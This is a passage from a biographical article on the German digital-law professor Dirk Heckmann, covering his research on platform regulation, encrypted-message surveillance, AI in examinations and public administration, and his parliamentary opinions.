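Heckmann joined both the Department of Informatics and the School of Governance. Wolfgang A. Herrmann, then TUM's president, attributed this to the university's "cross-disciplinary spirit", but there were also practical reasons. If software is to block unlawful uploads, computer scientists have to know what it can recognise, and lawyers and political scientists have to ask who chose the rule and how a user can challenge it. TUM also has no law faculty he could have joined.

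In 2020 he founded the TUM Center for Digital Public Services (CDPS). According to bidt, its purpose is to give digitalisation in the public interest a secure legal basis. His first research centre in Passau had a similar aim, looking for lawful ways to carry out projects that legal objections were holding up.

Heckmann was already a director of bidt when TUM appointed him. The institute belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. In 2024 it had nine directors, who are professors from several universities and run interdisciplinary research projects together. Stephan Jäger became its managing director at the start of 2026, according to the academy's *Neuer Geschäftsführer für das bidt* (2026). Heckmann told bidt that the chair at TUM and the seat on the institute's board were the best things that could have happened to him.

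### Copyright and insults online

Heckmann and Hannah Schmid-Petri, a professor of science communication in Passau, ran ReDiKo, a project on regulating digital communication platforms. The EU was then preparing the Digital Services Act, on platforms' duties over illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, on the power of the largest platforms. According to idw, the two professors wanted to find out what society needed from such rules and to develop options for lawmakers.

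The team first studied what people who upload material thought of Germany's version of the EU copyright reform and which rules they would prefer. It also compared attitudes to filtering required by law with attitudes to Content ID, the filter YouTube runs voluntarily.

*Insults on social media* (2024), which Heckmann wrote with Doseva, Carathanassis and one other author, examined how often users experience insults online and offline and how they react. According to the University of Passau, the study considered only insults that are clearly illegal in Germany, such as serious denigration, abuse using faecal language and attacks on human dignity. Victims experienced such insults more often offline than online.

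A platform must delete an insult of this kind quickly once somebody reports it, but users reported only half of the attacks, according to bidt's press release *Insults on social media*. Trust in the state was also low, at 30% for the Bundestag, 48% for public prosecutors and 46% for the national courts, according to idw. These figures weaken Heckmann's earlier prediction to ARAG that the first judgments against online abuse would deter other offenders, because courts can't rule on attacks they never hear about. The figures don't prove that distrust keeps victims silent, since some people may find an insult too trivial to report.

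In a statement on planned legislation, the ReDiKo team recommended letting users report an insult and apply for legal protection on the platform itself, through a procedure coordinated with the courts. It wanted the authorities to use account suspensions with particular restraint, according to bidt's *Challenges of regulating digital communication platforms*. The caution makes sense because a suspension also blocks any lawful posts the person might have made. The project finished by the end of 2025.

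### Access to encrypted messages

Heckmann works with the computer scientist Felix Freiling and the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer on SEpES, a project about state intrusion into personal devices. According to bidt's *Intrusion into personal devices by law enforcement authorities (SEpES)*, German investigators have long been able to tap telephone lines, but this is of little use if suspects write to each other on Signal or WhatsApp, because the messages are encrypted in transit.

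In 2017 the legislature therefore added two powers to the Code of Criminal Procedure. Source telecommunication surveillance lets investigators read messages on the suspect's device before encryption or after decryption. The online search lets them collect data from the device more generally. A phone can hold years of photographs, notes and location data, so an online search can reveal far more about its owner than a tapped conversation.

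The project also asks what the public will accept. In 2026 Heckmann and six colleagues published a survey experiment on the acceptance of state surveillance of private telecommunications in Germany. The lead author, Bruno Albert, had set out the design of what is presumably the same experiment in a conference abstract. Albert, in *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones*, planned to question 1,000 people in Germany in January 2025. He argued that people have no fixed opinion of surveillance and judge each measure by its details, so he varied five of them:

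- whether the aim is to fight terrorism or crime in general
- what type of data the authorities monitor
- how many people the measure could affect
- whether the authorities need a court order
- whether they use artificial intelligence

Some participants might read about an anti-terrorism measure that needs a court order, and others about the same measure without one. If the first group approves more often, the court order is the likely reason, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups. Even if each person judged only one description, about 500 people would see each version, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly six percentage points. An ordinary poll about support for "surveillance" couldn't isolate the effect of the court order.

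The method can help a legislature choose between safeguards. It can't determine whether a measure is constitutional, because the secrecy of telecommunications also protects people whose surveillance the majority would accept.

### Technology, statutes and risk

Heckmann often starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law". He told bidt that technology was taking over jobs that law used to do, such as balancing interests and resolving conflicts. Traditionally, a musician whose song appears online without permission sues afterwards, whereas an upload filter stops the song from appearing. Heckmann concluded that lawyers should help design systems that prevent breaches, instead of only judging them later, and that legal training has to change accordingly.

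Heckmann prefers adaptable technical standards to statutes, which he calls snapshots, because technology changes quickly and because the internet is global while legal systems are national. National rules that work well enough offline contradict each other online, and each state loses some of its power to steer behaviour.

His most direct criticism of German lawyers is in a 2023 keynote whose title means "Courage to take risks". Anyone who wants to stop a digital innovation on legal grounds, argued Heckmann, in *Mut zum Risiko*, should first ask how well founded the alleged breach is, what weight the innovation deserves in view of competing rights, and whether there is another solution. He applied this to four disputes:

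| Dispute | Legal objection | Heckmann's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic patient records | Access settings are too coarse, so doctors may see findings that don't concern them | Use is voluntary, unlawful access is unlikely, and going without digital records also endangers health |
| Microsoft Teams in education | The software sends personal data to the United States, and there is too little transparency | Regulators disagree about the risk, and the right to education may depend on taking part online |
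| Public bodies' social media pages | The cookies are unlawful, and there is no effective agreement on joint responsibility | The state has a constitutional duty to inform the public, whose habits have changed |
| ChatGPT at universities | Students don't do their own work, which is unfair to others | A ban is unenforceable under the rule of law, and universities can design better examinations |

In each case he wanted lawyers and authorities to take a "constructive" and "weighing" attitude, offering a solution along with their concerns and considering the rights on both sides. He also proposed requiring data protection authorities to assess the consequences of their own interventions.

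The patient record shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Heckmann quoted Sarah Rachut's argument that rules on the record can't violate a patient's right to control personal data if using the record is voluntary. But a year earlier, he and Wiedemann had warned in *Konstruktive Weiterentwicklung der Rechtsordnung* that dependence on data processing can cast doubt on whether a choice is voluntary. Since 2025, insurers have created a record for every patient who doesn't object, so the argument from consent is weaker now than in 2023.

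Heckmann also attacked the idea of fining companies for data protection breaches that were not their fault, calling it a symbol of timidity. He argued that many duties under the General Data Protection Regulation become clear only over time, as the technology develops and cases slowly reach the EU's Court of Justice, and that nobody should have to do the impossible in the meantime. In December 2023, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the court ruled that a fine requires intent or negligence. It set a fairly low bar, however, since a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know that it was breaking the regulation.

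In *Das Untermaß aller Dinge*, another lecture that year, Heckmann pointed out that Germany ranked 35th of 38 OECD countries for fibre-optic connections. He called the country completely overregulated, except that it had no rules on which risks are acceptable or how to deal with mistakes. He blamed the slow progress on the authorities rather than on the data protection regulation itself, which he said they sometimes interpret one-sidedly, as if data protection were a "super fundamental right".

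The title of that lecture plays on the *Untermaßverbot*, the constitutional rule that the state must not do too little to protect people's rights. Heckmann argues that leaving health data unused can breach this rule, because doctors then lack a factual basis for diagnosis and treatment, and people suffer or die. This is his best argument for taking more risk, because it compares the danger of using data with the danger of not using it. It does not establish which uses of data would save lives and which would merely be convenient.

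### Examinations and AI agents

The dispute over ChatGPT led to a research project, AFFAIRE. Heckmann and his colleagues review universities' examination rules and propose reforms, so that students and teachers know which uses of AI are allowed. bidt's *Legal uncertainty through generative AI* also mentions preparing students for digital workplaces.

If a detection program marks a student's essay as probably machine-written, the university would have to prove cheating before failing her. The program's estimate is poor proof, especially if she can't examine how it reached the result. An oral examination on the essay would avoid much of the problem, as would a task in which students may use AI but have to criticise what it produces. In 2026 Heckmann, Carolin Fuß and Pascal Bronner published an article on the legal questions of AI in schools and universities.

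His recent talks for AFFAIRE go beyond education to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In one, he asks whether agents in public administration are a "Kafkaesque" development, in another how far companies may delegate tasks to AI, and in a third how much human involvement a legal procedure needs.

His earlier lectures already contain part of his answer. In 2023 he said that a digital state needs centralisation and automation, because only these bring real gains in efficiency. He also expected digital applications to replace the skilled staff needed to introduce them. But he and Wiedemann thought that where fundamental rights are particularly at stake, the state could hand decisions to machines only within limits.

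Similarly, under paragraph 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a machine may issue an administrative decision by itself only if a legal provision allows this and the authority has no discretion. An agent could therefore collect the documents for a building permit, but it could not decide alone whether to grant an exception that the law leaves to the authority's judgment. Cases between these two are harder. An official who approves hundreds of an agent's drafts a day formally makes each decision, but may not really consider any of them.

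### Legal certainty and democratic control

Flexible or automated rules can weaken both legal certainty and democratic control. Parliament debates a statute in public and publishes the text, and a court can review it, but nobody votes on the settings of an upload filter. If a comedian's parody contains ten seconds of a pop song, a filter may block it even though it is legal, and he may never find out why. Weighing competing rights in every case is also unpredictable, and a head teacher who wants to know whether her school may use Teams needs the same answer from every official.

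Heckmann accepts part of this. According to bidt, he considers upload filters legally and ethically problematic and is looking for solutions compatible with the common good. He also wanted his proposed technical standards to ensure that automated processes reflect the political will and all legal requirements.

He and Wiedemann also addressed democratic control in their 2022 lecture. They argued that large platforms can act as lawmakers when they all impose the same rules and the state can do little about it. These private lawmakers follow mainly economic considerations, have no democratic legitimacy and are accountable to no one. Heckmann and Wiedemann therefore wanted *more* regulation of platforms, including:

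- outright bans on certain practices, such as ranking one's own products above those of competitors
- duties to report to democratically legitimate institutions
- possibly a compulsory representative of the public interest in a platform's management
- basic digital infrastructure provided by the state

This is a good reply on democratic control, at least for the big platforms, but it is less convincing on legal certainty. In his habilitation thesis, Heckmann insisted that a norm stays valid until an authorised body ends it, so that people know which rules to follow. People have less of that certainty when a group of experts keeps revising a standard, unless somebody with authority publishes each version and says when it takes effect. Heckmann could reasonably require this for technical standards too, and he would lose little of the flexibility he wants.

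### Opinions for two parliaments

In 2026 Heckmann advised the Bundestag's transport committee on changes to the Road Traffic Act. The CDU/CSU group had proposed him as an expert. He fell ill before the hearing on 23 February and took part only through a written opinion, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 21. Sitzung* (2026). He wrote the opinion, numbered 21(15)56-F, with Joanna Klauser and Pascal Bronner.

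The bill created a digital driving licence to supplement the card and allowed towns to monitor parking digitally. A camera car records number plates as it drives down a street, and software checks which vehicles may park there. This requires fewer staff, but the cameras also record everyone who has parked correctly. bidt lists the opinion under SEpES, its surveillance project, so Heckmann probably dealt with the parking provisions.

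One dispute at the hearing related to Heckmann's own concerns about rules and technology. The bill required authorities to convert number plates into hash values, strings of characters that stand in for the plates. Roman Ringwald, a lawyer who advises towns, objected that a statute meant to last for years should not prescribe a single technology. He also wanted officials to know the plate so they could go back and check the car.

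The committee recommended several changes in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026). One requires authorities to keep a log when they collect, combine or delete the data. The log must contain the number plate or its hash value, the car's location and the time, so this safeguard creates another record of where people have parked. The report summarises the views of the seven experts who attended but not Heckmann's, and there is no basis for crediting him with any of the changes. Parliament has since passed the reform, and all German municipalities can now use digital parking control, according to Agora Verkehrswende's *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle*.

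He wrote the other opinion with Klauser and Nicolas Ziegler for the interior and legal affairs committee of the Schleswig-Holstein parliament, which published it as Umdruck 20/6959. It concerns a bill of 24 March 2026 to develop the state's police powers, a familiar subject for Heckmann, who began as a specialist in public law and security law. The two opinions are unlikely to raise doubts about his impartiality at the Bavarian Constitutional Court because neither was about Bavarian law.

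### Collected writings, honours and present posts

Heckmann marked his 65th birthday with *Recht und Sicherheit der Digitalisierung*, a volume of his selected writings from 2000 to 2025 that has the same name as his chair. It contains 65 texts on 1,088 pages. Anne Paschke, his co-editor on the internet law commentary, presented it at the Bavarian Academy on 17 December 2025. In a video message praising him, the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär of the CSU, called him the first constitutional lawyer in Germany to study law and digitalisation so intensively. Bär has long known him through working groups and committees.

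The keynote speaker, IT lawyer Chan-jo Jun, was less conciliatory about regulation than Heckmann usually is. He criticised the compromises in the General Data Protection Regulation and said judges too readily believe companies that blame an algorithm for what they can't do. According to bidt's *Democratic rule of law on demand*, Heckmann described his own texts as "protocols of a radical change".

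The same account dates his Federal Cross of Merit to November 2025, but the Bavarian state government had reported the ceremony on 29 October. The Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, presented the award on behalf of the federal president at a Munich theatre. Heckmann received the Cross of Merit on Ribbon, the second-lowest class of the order. bidt attributed the honour to his contributions to digital law, his work on the federal ethics commissions and his founding of the CDPS. Heckmann said he saw the award partly as recognition for a subject that had long not been accepted.

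He turned 66 in 2026, which is close to the usual retirement age for German professors. TUM still listed him as holder of the chair in June, and so did bidt in November, along with his roles as a member of its board and a judge of the Bavarian Constitutional Court. By December 2026 there was no sign of a retirement or a successor.
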